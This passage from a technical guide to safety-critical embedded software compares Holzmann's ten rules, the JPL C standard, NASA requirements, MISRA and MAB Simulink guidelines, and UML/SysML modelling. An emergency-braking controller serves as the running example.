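    uint16_t best = UINT16_MAX;
    uint32_t n;

    if (!c_assert(gap_m != NULL))
    {
        return false;
    }
    for (n = 0U; (n < MAX_OBJECTS) && (p != NULL); n++)
    {
        if (p->gap_m < best)
        {
            best = p->gap_m;
        }
        p = p->next;
    }
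    if (!c_assert(p == NULL))    /* too long, or circular */
    {
        return false;
    }
    *gap_m = best;
    return true;
}
```

This loop stops and returns an error if it has not reached the end of the list after 32 entries, as Holzmann recommends. Without this limit, if a memory fault made the last entry point back to the first, the loop would never end and the controller would stop responding.

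The limit is easy to prove because `n` starts at 0, rises by 1 on each pass, and does not change inside the loop body. If the controller calls the function once for each of four camera zones, the body runs at most 4 × 32 = 128 times per control cycle. If each pass takes no more than 20 clock cycles, the total is at most 2,560 clock cycles, or 32 microseconds on an 80 MHz processor. The rule limits only the number of passes, so engineers have to get the time per pass from the processor's documentation or from measurements.

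### Objections to particular rules

The ban on recursion is a particular problem for planning software because it rules out the most natural way to search a tree. Holzmann concedes that the ban may be the biggest surprise in the list, but thinks provable limits on the stack and on running time justify it. A programmer can usually replace the recursion with a loop and a fixed-size array, but must then decide how large to make the array and what happens when it is full.

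`nearest_gap` has three `return` statements, which some coding standards would forbid. Holzmann permits early returns because they are sometimes the simplest way to handle an error. MISRA took a similar position in 2025, when it disapplied its single-exit rule.

Holzmann says Rule 7 may be the most frequently violated of the ten. Taken literally, it requires a program to check even the return value of `printf`. He allows a programmer to discard a result with a `(void)` cast if the program would respond to an error in the same way as to success. This exception does not cover the quick fix `(void)read_gap(&gap_m)`, because a missing distance needs a different response from a valid one. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each cast is justified.

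Rule 9 is inconsistent about function pointers. The rule bans them outright, but the explanation beneath it allows them with a very strong justification.

Under Rule 10, programmers have to rewrite code that triggers a warning even if the warning is wrong. Holzmann defends this by saying that many developers have dismissed a warning as false and discovered much later that it was right. He also says that the best analysers had become accurate by 2006, though he gives no figures. But rewriting correct code can introduce a fault, and under MISRA a team can keep such code if it records the reason. A ban on warnings also favours less thorough tools, since an analyser that omits uncertain findings produces fewer warnings.

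Not every tool can check all ten rules. Perforce's *NASA Power of 10*, a datasheet for the company's Klocwork analyser, classes all ten as enforceable by static analysis, but the 2024.2 version of Klocwork enforces only seven. A project using that version would need another tool or a manual check for the other three.

### The JPL coding standard for C

In its Institutional Coding Standard for the C Programming Language, JPL (2009) combined the ten rules with MISRA-C:2004, the edition then current. The standard is mainly for flight software and has six levels of compliance:

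| Level | New rules | Running total | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Language compliance | 2 | 2 | Standard C only, no reliance on undefined or unspecified behaviour, no warnings |
| 2. Predictable execution | 10 | 12 | Loop limits, no recursion, no late memory allocation, rules for concurrent tasks |
| 3. Defensive coding | 7 | 19 | Small scopes, checks on parameters and results, assertions |
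| 4. Code clarity | 12 | 31 | Limits on the preprocessor, pointers and function length |
| 5. MISRA "shall" rules | 73 | 104 | MISRA's compulsory rules that levels 1 to 4 do not cover |
| 6. MISRA "should" rules | 16 | 120 | MISRA's advisory rules that levels 1 to 4 do not cover |

Levels 1 to 4 cover all ten of Holzmann's rules and correspond to 25 MISRA rules. A project can certify different parts of its code at different levels, and it records its choice in its software management plan. JPL expected new code to reach level 4 with no measurable effect on cost or schedule, but it gives no data to support this. For older code, the effort increases with each level.

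JPL uses "shall" for rules that programmers must follow and "should" for preferences, but a project has to justify every departure from a "should" rule. The "should" rules are therefore stricter than MISRA's advisory guidelines, which a project can depart from without formal justification. To break a "shall" rule, a project needs a waiver from a group of JPL software experts who do not work on the project. MISRA's sample deviation record is signed by the project's own software team leader and an engineering director.

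JPL also relaxed several of the ten rules:

| Subject | Holzmann | JPL |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | Average of two per function | Preferably one in each function of more than 10 lines |
| Pointers followed at a time | One | Preferably no more than two |
| Function pointers | None | Preferably only constant ones |
| Parameter checks | In every called function | In the called or the calling function, but always in the called one if several tasks use it |
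| Function length | About 60 lines | Preferably no more than 60 lines and six parameters |

#### Rules for concurrent tasks

JPL added five rules at level 2, numbered 6 to 10, because neither MISRA-C:2004 nor the ten rules covered programs that run several tasks at once.

Rule 7 forbids programmers to coordinate tasks by waiting for a fixed time. Suppose the braking task waits 5 milliseconds for the detector to write its results, which usually takes 3. If writing them takes 7 milliseconds in a crowded street, the braking task reads a list that is only partly updated. JPL says that using fixed delays this way has endangered spacecraft.

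Under Rules 6 and 8, tasks should communicate by sending messages, and each piece of shared data should have one owner at a time. Only that owner may change it. The detector would finish the list before sending it to the braking task, so the braking task could not see an incomplete list.

Rule 9 discourages locks, which a task uses to keep other tasks from using shared data. If the braking task locks the distance data and then waits for the log, while another task has locked the log and is waiting for the distance data, neither can continue, which is called a deadlock. If a project cannot avoid holding two locks at once, every task must take them in the same documented order.

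Rule 10 requires memory protection where the operating system provides it. Otherwise, programmers must leave safety margins filled with an unusual bit pattern. A monitoring task can regularly check the margin next to each stack, where a changed pattern shows that the stack has overflowed. This gives some protection if the calculated stack limit was wrong.

MISRA has since added its own guidelines on multithreading, but the JPL standard has not kept up with MISRA. The JPL standard calls for a review at least every five years, yet NASA's handbook still lists version 1.0 from 2009. A new project aiming for level 5 would therefore follow an edition of MISRA C that MISRA has replaced three times.

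### Ten rules compared with MISRA's 223 guidelines

MISRA has rules against all four faults in the first version of `must_brake`, but only one, the discarded result of `read_gap`, breaks a specific rule among the ten. Detecting the other three faults (the unset variable, the missing `break` and the eight-bit stopping distance) depends on the warnings that Rule 10 calls for, which vary with the tools and their settings. JPL's minimum options for the GCC compiler, `-Wall -pedantic`, report neither the missing `break` nor the eight-bit distance. JPL's longer list of suggested options includes `-Wconversion`, which reports the distance.

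Holzmann's ten rules cover some things that MISRA-C:2004 did not. The JPL standard lists the closest earlier rule for most of its own rules, and for loop limits, assertions and function length it cites only Holzmann. A program could comply with MISRA-C:2004 and still contain a loop for which no tool could determine the number of iterations.

Rule counts overstate the difference in length. JPL's version of the preprocessor rule covers four MISRA rules, and Rule 10 includes every check that the compiler and analyser can make. Holzmann's claim that most coding standards have well over 100 rules also looks doubtful, because only five of the 13 other rule sets that JPL lists as consulted have more than 100, and the shortest has ten.

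His argument about remembering the rules is stronger. Banks complains that many programmers never read the MISRA book, which suggests that they do not learn a long list even if a tool checks it for them. But a list short enough to remember leaves out many of C's hazards. JPL's levels are a sensible compromise because a team can learn 31 rules and rely on tools for most of the other 89.

### What NASA requires of its projects

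NASA's general rules for software are in a directive called NPR 7150.2. The current version, revision D, took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027 (NASA, 2022). NASA (2026) mentions plans for a revision E.

Requirement 4.4.3 makes the project manager responsible for selecting, defining and adhering to "software coding methods, standards, and criteria", but names no particular standard. NASA's *SWE-061*, the handbook page on this requirement, suggests MISRA C, CERT C (a standard for secure coding) or a standard from one of NASA's centres. It also shows that earlier revisions required projects to verify that their code followed the standard, until revision C dropped this. Other requirements in revision D still provide for checking. Projects must use static analysis tools during development and testing, and must verify that code meets their secure coding standard. NASA's software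 assurance staff must also analyse whether the code conforms.

The same page recommends checking flight code every night. Developers receive the results with any compiler warnings and have to resolve all of them before formal code review begins.

#### Choosing and tailoring the rules

In its guidance on coding standards, NASA describes how two centres have used this freedom. The Marshall Space Flight Center drafted six mandatory practices for all programming languages, and projects could add rules but not override these six. JPL requires every project to name its coding standard, which may be JPL's own, an adaptation of it, another existing standard or a new one. NASA also gives a minimal set of rules close to Holzmann's, and warns that programmers will soon stop using a standard that is too cumbersome.

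Projects can also ask for relief from the directive itself, which NASA calls tailoring. The request must give a reason and assess the risk, and the designated technical authority must approve it. If the change puts people at risk, they or their official representatives must formally accept that risk. Tashakkor (2024) notes in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* that centres, programmes and projects may also add their own requirements.

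The directive applies to JPL and other contractors only as far as their contracts specify. An assessor therefore needs the contract, the approved tailoring and the project's chosen coding standard to know which rules apply.

#### Extra requirements for safety-critical code

Safety-critical software must start in a known safe state, check its inputs and outputs, and reject out-of-sequence commands that could cause a hazard. No single software event may set off an identified hazard. These requirements concern the software's behavior, which coding rules mostly don't specify.

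Tests must also achieve 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA's *SWE-219* explains that every condition in a decision has to be both true and false during testing, and that the tests must show each condition affecting the outcome independently. Say the car brakes if there is a valid reading and the pedestrian is within stopping distance, or if the driver presses the pedal. Four tests are enough:

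| Valid reading | Within stopping distance | Driver presses pedal | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the reading is valid, the first and third only in the distance, and the last two only in the pedal. Testing every combination would take eight tests. Full coverage could still miss the eight-bit stopping distance, since a team could run all four tests at town speeds.

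Revision D also introduced a limit of 15 on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. NASA says its Chief Engineer had asked for a study of whether to require such a measure, to keep code from becoming so complicated that it leads to more errors. NASA's *SWE-220* gives the formula as E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N is the number of blocks in a diagram of the program's flow. The corrected `must_brake` has eight arrows and seven blocks, so its complexity is 3.

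The measure can exaggerate difficulty. A function whose `switch` handles 20 commands and a default case scores 21 even if each case is a single line. The project manager or technical authority can waive the limit in writing, and the handbook mentions state machines, which often take this form, as a possible reason.

The handbook is less reliable than the directive. NASA records that it added "AI raw content" to the pages on coding standards and complexity in August 2025. According to the complexity page, ISO 26262 mandates coding guidelines that enforce low complexity, but the standard only highly recommends low complexity as a topic for those guidelines. A project should take its obligations from the directive and treat the handbook as advice.

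#### Generated code and machine learning

NASA requires projects to verify automatically generated code to the same standards and by the same processes as hand-written code. Suppliers must also give NASA access to the models they used to generate the code.

NASA's handbook topic on software assurance for artificial intelligence, *8.25*, says that all of the directive's requirements still apply to machine learning. It advises projects not to use AI for safety-critical purposes unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough).

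The topic also says that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks. The pedestrian detector's inference code, for example, runs the same loops on every image, so processing one photograph of an empty road can execute almost every line without testing whether the network recognises a pedestrian. For MC/DC, the handbook instead calls on projects to show that each component of the network affects the output. This check could reveal a part of the detector that does nothing, but a network that overlooks the man in the dark coat can still pass.

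## Modelling control functions in Simulink

C code generated from a controller's Simulink diagram reproduces any mistake in the diagram, even if the code complies with MISRA C. The diagram therefore needs its own rules. An industry working group writes one set, the MathWorks Advisory Board (MAB) guidelines, and MISRA publishes another.

### From block diagram to production code

A Simulink model is a diagram that a computer can run. Each block performs an operation, and the lines between blocks carry values. The emergency-braking controller needs six blocks besides its inputs and output. In this example, the car is travelling at 50 km/h (1,389 cm/s) on a dry road, and the detector reports a pedestrian 10 metres ahead.

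| Block | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Speed × speed | 1,929,321 |
| Lookup Table | Braking the road allows, in cm/s² | 800 |
| Gain | 200 × the braking value | 160,000 |
| Product, set to divide | Stopping distance `stop_m`, in metres | 12 |
| Relational Operator | Is the pedestrian within `stop_m`? | True |
| Logical Operator | Is that true, and is the reading valid? | True, so the car brakes |

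MISRA (2025), in an introduction to its guidelines on automatic code generation, compares simulating a model to interpreting a program, and generating code from it to compiling one. A typical project goes through five steps:

1. Engineers connect the controller to a model of the car and the road, called a plant model, and simulate the two together. If the car stops too late, they change the diagram and run it again.
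2. They add information that the code generator needs, such as the data type of each signal and the integer width of the processor.
3. The code generator translates the model into C. MathWorks' own generator is Embedded Coder.
4. Programmers compile the generated code together with handwritten code such as `read_gap`.
5. Testers give the model and the compiled code the same inputs and compare the outputs.

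The last step is back-to-back testing, which compares the outputs of the model and the code. MISRA lists it among the requirements of ISO 26262 for this kind of development. ISO 26262 also lets a team run unit and integration tests on the model. Those results apply to the code only if the code behaves like the model, so a team that tests mainly on the model relies heavily on back-to-back testing. The outputs must be comparable but need not be identical, since floating-point results can differ slightly between a desktop computer and the car's processor.

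### The MathWorks Advisory Board guidelines

Manufacturers and suppliers write the MAB guidelines in two subgroups, JMAAB in Japan and NA-MAAB in the United States and Europe, according to MathWorks' *MAB Guidelines*. MathWorks hosts and maintains the guidelines but does not create them. The first version appeared in 2001. The guidelines were known as MAAB, with the extra A for "Automotive", until the working group revised and renamed them in version 5.0, MathWorks Advisory Board's *Control Algorithm Modeling Guidelines Using MATLAB, Simulink, and Stateflow* (2020).

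The current version is 6.0, which MathWorks (2024) includes in the Simulink documentation. It has nearly 170 rules in four groups:

- names of files, blocks, signals and data
- Simulink diagrams and their settings
- charts in Stateflow, a companion tool for drawing state machines and flow charts
- code in MathWorks' MATLAB language inside a model

Each rule has a permanent identifier, such as db_0141, whose letters identify its author. The rules have no categories like MISRA's "mandatory" and "required". Most have lettered parts, and each project chooses which parts to adopt and sets its own values, such as the font for block names. The two subgroups publish recommendations, which sometimes differ. For example, NA-MAAB recommends rule jc_0021, which sets up to a dozen diagnostics to "warning" or "error", but JMAAB does not support it. A customer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim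 to follow MAB unless the supplier also lists the parts and values that the project adopted.

MathWorks' Model Advisor can check all but eight of the rules automatically, although the team needs an additional licence.

### Applying six rules to the braking model

| Rule | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| db_0141 | Signals run from left to right, except in feedback loops, and parallel blocks from top to bottom | Readability |
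| db_0142 | A block's name goes below the block | Readers can tell which name belongs to which block |
| db_0081 | No line or block is left unconnected | Simulation errors, or no code at all |
| jc_0806 | Overflows and infinite or undefined results must cause an error in simulation | Invalid values come to light |
| jc_0794 | The algorithm avoids division by zero | Unintended behaviour |
| jc_0642 | If a block uses the "simplest" rounding, the settings must say whether signed division rounds down or towards zero | Unintended rounding |

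The first two rules affect the layout but not what the controller does. Under them, speed and distance go on the left of the braking model and the braking command goes on the right, so a reviewer can follow the calculation in order. Breaking them could still lead a reviewer to misread a faulty diagram and approve it.

Rule db_0081 can prevent a dangerous fault caused by an unconnected input. Suppose an engineer moves the last block and accidentally disconnects the line carrying the validity signal. Simulink treats an unconnected input as 0, or false, so the block never outputs true and the car never brakes.

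Rule jc_0806 can catch the overflow in the eight-bit `stop_m` from the handwritten code. With the diagnostic set to "error", the simulation stops when the value overflows, so the error is found only if someone simulates a high enough speed on ice.

The stopping distance calculation cannot divide by zero, because the lookup table contains only 800 and 100. An estimate of the time to a collision could, because the closing speed is 0 when the car follows a jogger at the same speed. MathWorks' *jc_0794* lets the engineer choose how to prevent this. A Saturation block could raise any closing speed below 1 cm/s to 1 cm/s. With the jogger 30 metres ahead, the estimate would then be 3,000 seconds and the car would not brake. According to MathWorks' *Check for division by zero in Simulink*, the automatic check for this rule needs a second licence, for Simulink Design Verifier.

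Rule jc_0642 concerns rounding in integer division. Suppose a model halves a relative speed of −7 cm/s using integers. The result is −4 cm/s if division rounds down and −3 cm/s if it rounds towards zero. C90 allows compilers to do either, so the code in the car could produce a different value from the simulation. Back-to-back testing would reveal the difference only if the test inputs included a negative odd number.

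Engineers have to check some of the other rules by eye. For example, MathWorks says the Model Advisor cannot verify jc_0805, which covers invalid inputs to numerical blocks.

### MISRA's autocode guidelines

MISRA's guidelines for generated code, the MISRA AC series, originally had a document for each of four levels. MISRA now maintains modelling guidelines only for the top two.

| Level | Current guidance | Documents MISRA has withdrawn |
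|---|---|---|
| Any graphical modelling language | MISRA AC GMG:2023 | None |
| Simulink and Stateflow | MISRA AC SLSF:2023 | None |
| Code generator | The toolmaker's own guidance | MISRA AC TL, for the generator TargetLink |
| Target language | MISRA C | MISRA AC AGC |

MISRA reasons that toolmakers are better able to keep guidance current as they update their tools, and it has moved the advice on generated C into MISRA C. It still advises projects to cover all four levels, so a team also needs guidance from the maker of its code generator. The series covers dataflow languages such as Simulink. It leaves out UML and SysML because engineers generate code from them less often.

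MISRA AC SLSF is stricter than MAB about settings and blocks. Its amendment for MATLAB R2025a (MISRA, 2025) requires an unconnected input to cause an error, whereas MAB's jc_0021 also accepts a warning. A team needs a formal deviation to suppress a diagnostic that would stop the tool. The team should investigate warnings but can leave them unresolved without a deviation.

The same amendment lists which blocks engineers may use in a controller and which in a plant model. For example, they may use the Integrator block only in plant models, because it works in continuous time and a controller runs in discrete time steps. MISRA bars the ready-made Divide block from both, although a Product block can do the same calculation.

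The lists change with MATLAB releases, so an upgrade can make an unchanged model non-compliant. For release R2023b, MISRA (2024) allowed the Math Function block in controllers without distinguishing between its functions. The R2025a list allows the block's "square" function in plant models only. A controller that uses this function to square the speed would comply with the older list but not the newer one.

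The R2023b list also bars the Assertion block and the ready-made range checks. This is hard to reconcile with Holzmann's advice to write at least two assertions per function, so a team that wants to follow both would have to add the assertions some other way.

A project that uses both MAB and MISRA AC SLSF should settle a few display options in advance. For example, MAB's sample settings hide the markers that show which blocks come from a shared library, while MISRA AC SLSF requires them to be visible. MAB leaves the choice to the project, so the team can show the markers without breaking the MAB rule.

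### Models in aircraft software

DO-331, the model-based development supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, distinguishes a specification model, which expresses high-level requirements, from a design model, which defines how the software meets them. A single model cannot be both. If a team generates code from the braking model, it is a design model, and its requirements have to be recorded elsewhere, so that a reviewer can compare the model with an independent statement of what the car should do.

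MathWorks offers separate high-integrity guidelines for projects under DO-178C and DO-331, ISO 26262 or the standards for medical and railway software. An aircraft team would normally start with the high-integrity guidelines, since the MAB guidelines are a general set for control algorithms.

### C rules that MISRA relaxes for generated code

A code generator can also produce code with undefined behaviour. MISRA attributes this to features of the model, the added information, the user's settings or the generator's programming. The output therefore still has to comply with MISRA C, but many rules have a lower category for generated code.

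MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Compliance Summary Tables* identifies at least 32 rules that are required for handwritten C and weaker for generated C. Of these, 23 become advisory and nine move to an extra category called "readability". All four faults in the handwritten `must_brake` broke specific rules, and three of those rules are among the 32:

| Rule | Handwritten C | Generated C |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1: do not read a variable before setting it | Mandatory | Mandatory |
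| 10.3: do not assign a value to a narrower type | Required | Advisory |
| 16.3: end each `switch` clause with `break` | Required | Advisory |
| 17.7: use the value a function returns | Required | Readability |

Many of the relaxed rules guard against human mistakes, such as occasionally forgetting a `break`. A deterministic generator translates the same pattern the same way every time, so its maker can test the pattern and correct it for every user. Rules that directly prevent undefined behaviour, such as Rule 9.1 and the rule on shift counts, keep their category because the result is just as unpredictable whether a person or a generator writes the code.

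This argument is weaker for Rule 10.3, because an eight-bit `stop_m` comes from the data type an engineer chose in the model, which the generator reproduces. Embedded Coder generally adds an explicit cast, so the generated code can comply with Rule 10.3 and still turn 312 into 56. The model's overflow diagnostics and tests that cover high speeds have to catch this fault. A project that accepts the relaxed category should check that those diagnostics are on.

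The team also has to select the right categories in its analyser. MathWorks' *Use generated code requirements (-misra-c-2023-agc-mode)* explains that Polyspace applies the relaxed categories by default only when the user starts the analysis from Simulink. The same file can therefore get a different report when an engineer analyses it outside Simulink. The option changes the rules' categories but not which rules Polyspace checks.

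### What the vendor's compliance tables leave out

MathWorks publishes its tables to help customers prepare their own compliance statements. MathWorks' *Developing a MISRA C Standard Compliance Statement* explains that, for each release, the company generates code from a large set of test models and analyses it with Polyspace, its own analyser. The company warns that other tools may give different results. Because the tables describe only code from these test models, a project still has to analyse the code from its own model.

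The evaluation leaves out handwritten code, third-party libraries and the code generator's tool chain. MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Compliance Summary Tables* also excludes custom code. These exclusions apply to `read_gap` in the braking function, so someone has to check `read_gap` and its connection to the generated code separately.

An assessor should check the individual entries and notes in the C tables instead of relying on their introduction. The introduction states that no rule marked as noncompliant is mandatory or required for generated code, but the tables mark two required rules as noncompliant: Rule 1.5, which bans obsolescent language features, and Rule 21.24, which bans the standard library's random-number functions. The notes add exceptions to other entries; for example, code for some hardware support packages, including the one for the Raspberry Pi, may break Rule 9.1.

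### A compliant model with the wrong number

Suppose an engineer types 2,000 instead of 200 into the Gain block. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the model now calculates a stopping distance of 1 metre instead of 12, so the car brakes far too late. The diagram still runs from left to right, every line is connected and nothing overflows. The generated code complies with MISRA C as well as before. Back-to-back testing also passes, because the model and the code both give 1 metre.

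To find the mistake, someone has to compare the result with a figure from outside the model, such as a requirement or a test-track measurement. If the plant model were realistic, the simulation would show the car hitting the pedestrian. But if the same engineer had put the same wrong number into it, the simulation could look fine.

### Neural-network blocks

Engineers can also put a trained network into a Simulink model, using blocks sold by MathWorks that load the network from a file. The pedestrian detector could then be in the same diagram as the controller. None of the rule titles in MAB version 6.0 mentions neural networks, and MISRA's lists of mathematical, logic, lookup-table and discrete blocks do not include a neural-network block. A team that wants to use such a block should check the list for its MATLAB release and, if the block is missing, assess it against the criteria in rule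 MISRA AC SLSF 005.

The general rules still apply to such a block. A model checker can examine its name, position, connections and signal data types, and the simulation can stop if an output is infinite or undefined. Back-to-back testing can show whether C code generated from the network gives the same outputs as the network in simulation. None of these checks tests whether the network recognises pedestrians.

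Building the network from ordinary blocks would make its structure visible, but would not show whether its weights are right. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. Gain, Add and Saturation blocks can do this, and MISRA allows all three in controllers. The checker could then inspect every block and line, but it cannot determine whether a weight should be 0.8 or −0.8. If someone had labelled the pedestrians in the training images as lamp posts, the trained network would have the same blocks and connections and would pass the same checks.

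## Modelling system structure and behaviour in UML and SysML

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, publishes the Unified Modeling Language (UML) and the Systems Modeling Language (SysML). Both define notations for describing software and systems, and each team decides how to use them, so they are more like the C standard than MISRA C. A supplier that follows MISRA C or the MAB guidelines has committed to rules that a customer can check, while one that uses SysML has specified only the notation of its diagrams. A valid SysML diagram can still describe unsafe behaviour, such as a car releasing its brakes whenever a pedestrian appears.

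OMG (2025) describes SysML as a language for many engineering methods, each of which may add its own constraints. Dollinger, Rhein and colleagues (2021), in *Be Lean*, point out that UML's standard diagrams contain no discipline-specific knowledge. They modelled an experimental autopilot in a different tool and supplied this knowledge themselves, defining component types for aircraft functions and equipment and adding modelling guidelines, templates and validation rules. An assessor should ask a UML or SysML project for the equivalent documents.

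### What the languages offer an embedded team

UML comes from software design, and its central element is the class, a type of software object. SysML adapts UML to whole systems. Its central element is the block, which can represent software, hardware or a complete subsystem.

| Element | Use in the braking function | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | The camera, detector, controller and brakes are parts of one function | Nobody is responsible for one of the parts |
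| Ports and interfaces | The detector sends a distance in metres and a validity signal | The controller expects centimetres |
| State machine | The function is in Monitoring, Braking or Fault, and events move it between them | There is no way out of Fault |
| Requirements | "Do not brake on an invalid reading" | No component or test covers the requirement |

UML has the first three in some form, while SysML adds requirements as elements of the model. Engineers can link the requirement about invalid readings to the safety goal it derives from, the block that should satisfy it and the test that verifies it. If the safety goal changes, they can follow the links to find the affected blocks and tests. A tool can also list requirements that have no test, but it cannot check whether a linked test is adequate.

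### Where UML leaves the meaning open

According to MISRA, modelling languages vary greatly in how precisely they define their diagrams. A UML state machine handles one event at a time, but UML does not define the order in which it takes waiting events, which could matter in the braking function.

Suppose the function is in Monitoring. The event `pedestrianClose` moves it to Braking, and `readingLost` moves it to Fault, where the car does not brake. There are no other transitions. Both events arrive while the processor is busy, and UML allows the tool to take either one first. If it takes `pedestrianClose` first, the car starts braking, and the machine then discards `readingLost` because Braking has no transition for it. If it takes `readingLost` first, the machine goes to Fault and discards `pedestrianClose`, so the car never brakes.

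The team can remove this ambiguity by adding a transition from Braking to Fault on `readingLost`. Both orders then end in Fault. The team has to decide in the hazard analysis whether the car should stop braking at that point.

Profiles are one way to narrow UML. They adapt the language to a particular field by adding stereotypes (new kinds of element), properties and constraints. SysML version 1 is a UML profile, as is MARTE, which covers real-time and embedded systems. A car maker could define a "safety-related" stereotype with a property for the ASIL and a constraint that every block with that stereotype must have a requirement. That would make models more uniform but would not settle the order of events.

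Executable subsets specify behaviour more directly. fUML, a "foundational subset" of UML, defines precisely how a model runs. OMG published version 1.4 in December 2018. It covers classes and activities (flow charts of actions), and a companion specification, *Precise Semantics of UML State Machines*, covers state machines. Like MISRA C, these are language subsets, and if a model stays within them, its behaviour depends much less on the tool that runs it.

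### What SysML v2 changes

OMG defined SysML v2 on a new formal core, the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML), rather than as a UML profile, as SysML v1 was. NIST (2023), whose staff worked on the language, describes the underlying modelling technique as more precise and complete. Engineers can write a model as text as well as draw it, so they can compare versions line by line as they do with code. Other tools can access the model through a standard programming interface.

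Part of the braking function could look like this in the textual notation, leaving out imports and the definitions of `GapPort` and `BrakeController`:

```
part def PedestrianDetector {
    attribute cameraTilt_deg : Real;  // downward tilt from braking
    attribute gapError_m : Real;      // reported minus true distance
    port gapOut : GapPort;
}

requirement def GapAccuracy {
    subject d : PedestrianDetector;
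    assume constraint { d.cameraTilt_deg <= 1.0 }
    require constraint { d.gapError_m <= 1.0 }
}

part def EmergencyBraking {
    part detector : PedestrianDetector;
    part controller : BrakeController;
    connect detector.gapOut to controller.gapIn;
    satisfy requirement accuracy : GapAccuracy by detector;
}
```

Under `GapAccuracy`, the detector may overestimate the distance by at most one metre while the camera tilts downwards by no more than one degree. A requirement in SysML version 1 is essentially text with an identifier. In version 2 it is a kind of constraint, as *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* (2026) explains, so a tool can evaluate it once the model contains the values.

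#### Status and uptake in 2026

OMG published SysML 2.0 as a formal standard in September 2025, 18 years after version 1.0, and issued KerML 1.0 and the programming interface the same month. Contributors to the language include Airbus, Boeing, Siemens and MathWorks. SysML 2.0 is also being developed as an international standard. *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists 7 April 2026 as the start of work on the ISO/IEC committee draft.

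Most projects have not yet moved to SysML version 2. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, still call version 1 the dominant systems modelling language, and their own tools run on it through connections they describe as brittle. Few models that conform to version 2 are public. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents 604 conforming models, all written by language models, as a meaningful addition. Pfeiffer, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins*, found surprisingly little use of UML or SysML in the German car industry.

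*Evaluation of SysML v2 for use in Collaborative MBSE* (Watkins, 2025) reports an aerospace working group's two-year study of whether manufacturers and suppliers could exchange SysML v2 models. It concludes that widespread adoption probably depends on later 2.x releases. The group found no standard way to store a diagram's layout, and the textual notation omits the permanent identifiers of model elements. If a supplier renames `detector` in a text file, the manufacturer's tool may be unable to match it to the original part, and links to requirements and tests could break.

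OMG's standard includes a specification for transforming version 1 models to version 2, so Watkins goes too far in also listing "no path" between the versions as an obstacle. Tools may not apply the specification reliably to a large existing model, so a team should try it on its own model before committing to the change.

### Why code generation has lagged behind Simulink

Engineers generate code from UML and SysML less often than from Simulink. MISRA does not explain why, but the braking function suggests two likely reasons.

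A SysML block diagram shows that a braking controller receives a distance and sends a braking command, but it does not contain the formula for the stopping distance. An engineer can add the formula, often as a fragment of C, but that means writing the difficult part of the code by hand. A Simulink diagram expresses the formula itself, so a code generator can produce the code from it.

UML does not fully define what its diagrams mean, which is a bigger problem when code is generated from them than when people only read them. Code from two generators could process waiting events in different orders, so cars built from the same model could behave differently. ISO 26262 calls for an unambiguous graphical notation, so a team would have to establish which interpretation its generator uses and make sure that reviewers read the diagrams the same way. SysML v2 eases this problem with a more precise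 definition and also has its own notation for calculations, but it is too new to have a production record like Simulink's.

A common compromise is to describe the system in SysML and build the controller in Simulink. Engineers then have to maintain the links between the two tools, which Dollinger and colleagues call a big challenge. They chose System Composer, a MathWorks tool built on Simulink, to keep the architecture and control design in one environment. Baras and colleagues use SysML to generate only the configuration that starts a robot's existing software components with the right settings.

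### Representing a learned component

The SysML listing gives the pedestrian detector a port and a requirement, like any other part, and does not show that it contains a neural network. This lets the team retrain or replace the network without redrawing the system. But Baras and colleagues criticise industry for plugging learned components into models as black boxes and fitting the safety argument afterwards, which they say makes certification harder.

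Their own method links the model to test results. In one demonstration, they gave each of three robots a navigation requirement, ran the robots and wrote each one's score back into its block. A positive score means the robot met its requirement. Two robots scored 0.199 and 0.999, and the third scored −0.04, a slight violation that an engineer could then see in the model.

#### Adding the data and the training steps

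Other researchers have modelled the development of the network. *Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) defines stereotypes for data sources, the format and valid range of each data item, and the steps of a machine-learning task. A state diagram gives the order of the steps. *Code Generation for Machine Learning using Model-Driven Engineering and SysML* (2023) shows how to generate machine-learning code from such models.

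With these stereotypes, the team could record which image archive the detector learned from, that pixel values range from 0 to 255, and that the program resizes images before training. A tool could check the pixel values against that range, but it could not determine from the model whether the archive contains enough pictures taken at dusk.

#### Labelling uncertainty

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) extends SysML v2 with labels for uncertainty, based on another OMG standard. One example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. When a sensor signal arrives, the software normally moves from waiting to deciding whether to speed up or slow down. A second transition leaves it waiting if the radar is blocked. The labels record that the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, that more sensors could partly reduce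 it, and that the resulting collision risk has a high impact.

A reviewer can see from these labels that someone has considered a blocked radar. The labels connect the transitions to the state of the radar, but both transitions start in the same state and respond to the same signal, and neither has a condition, so the ordinary SysML part of the model does not determine which one happens. The example also gives no probability of a blockage.

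Labels are more useful when they contain numbers. In a fuel-economy model, Zhang and colleagues give a 33-inch wheel a tolerance of 1.5 per cent, so the analysis can use a range from 32.505 to 33.495 inches. They think the labels could also support analysis of how uncertainty spreads through a system, but say this still needs empirical evidence.

#### Checking that the components fit together

The `assume` line in `GapAccuracy` makes a stronger check possible. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) treats a SysML v2 requirement as a contract. The component must do what the requirement specifies if the assumption holds, but has no obligation if it fails.

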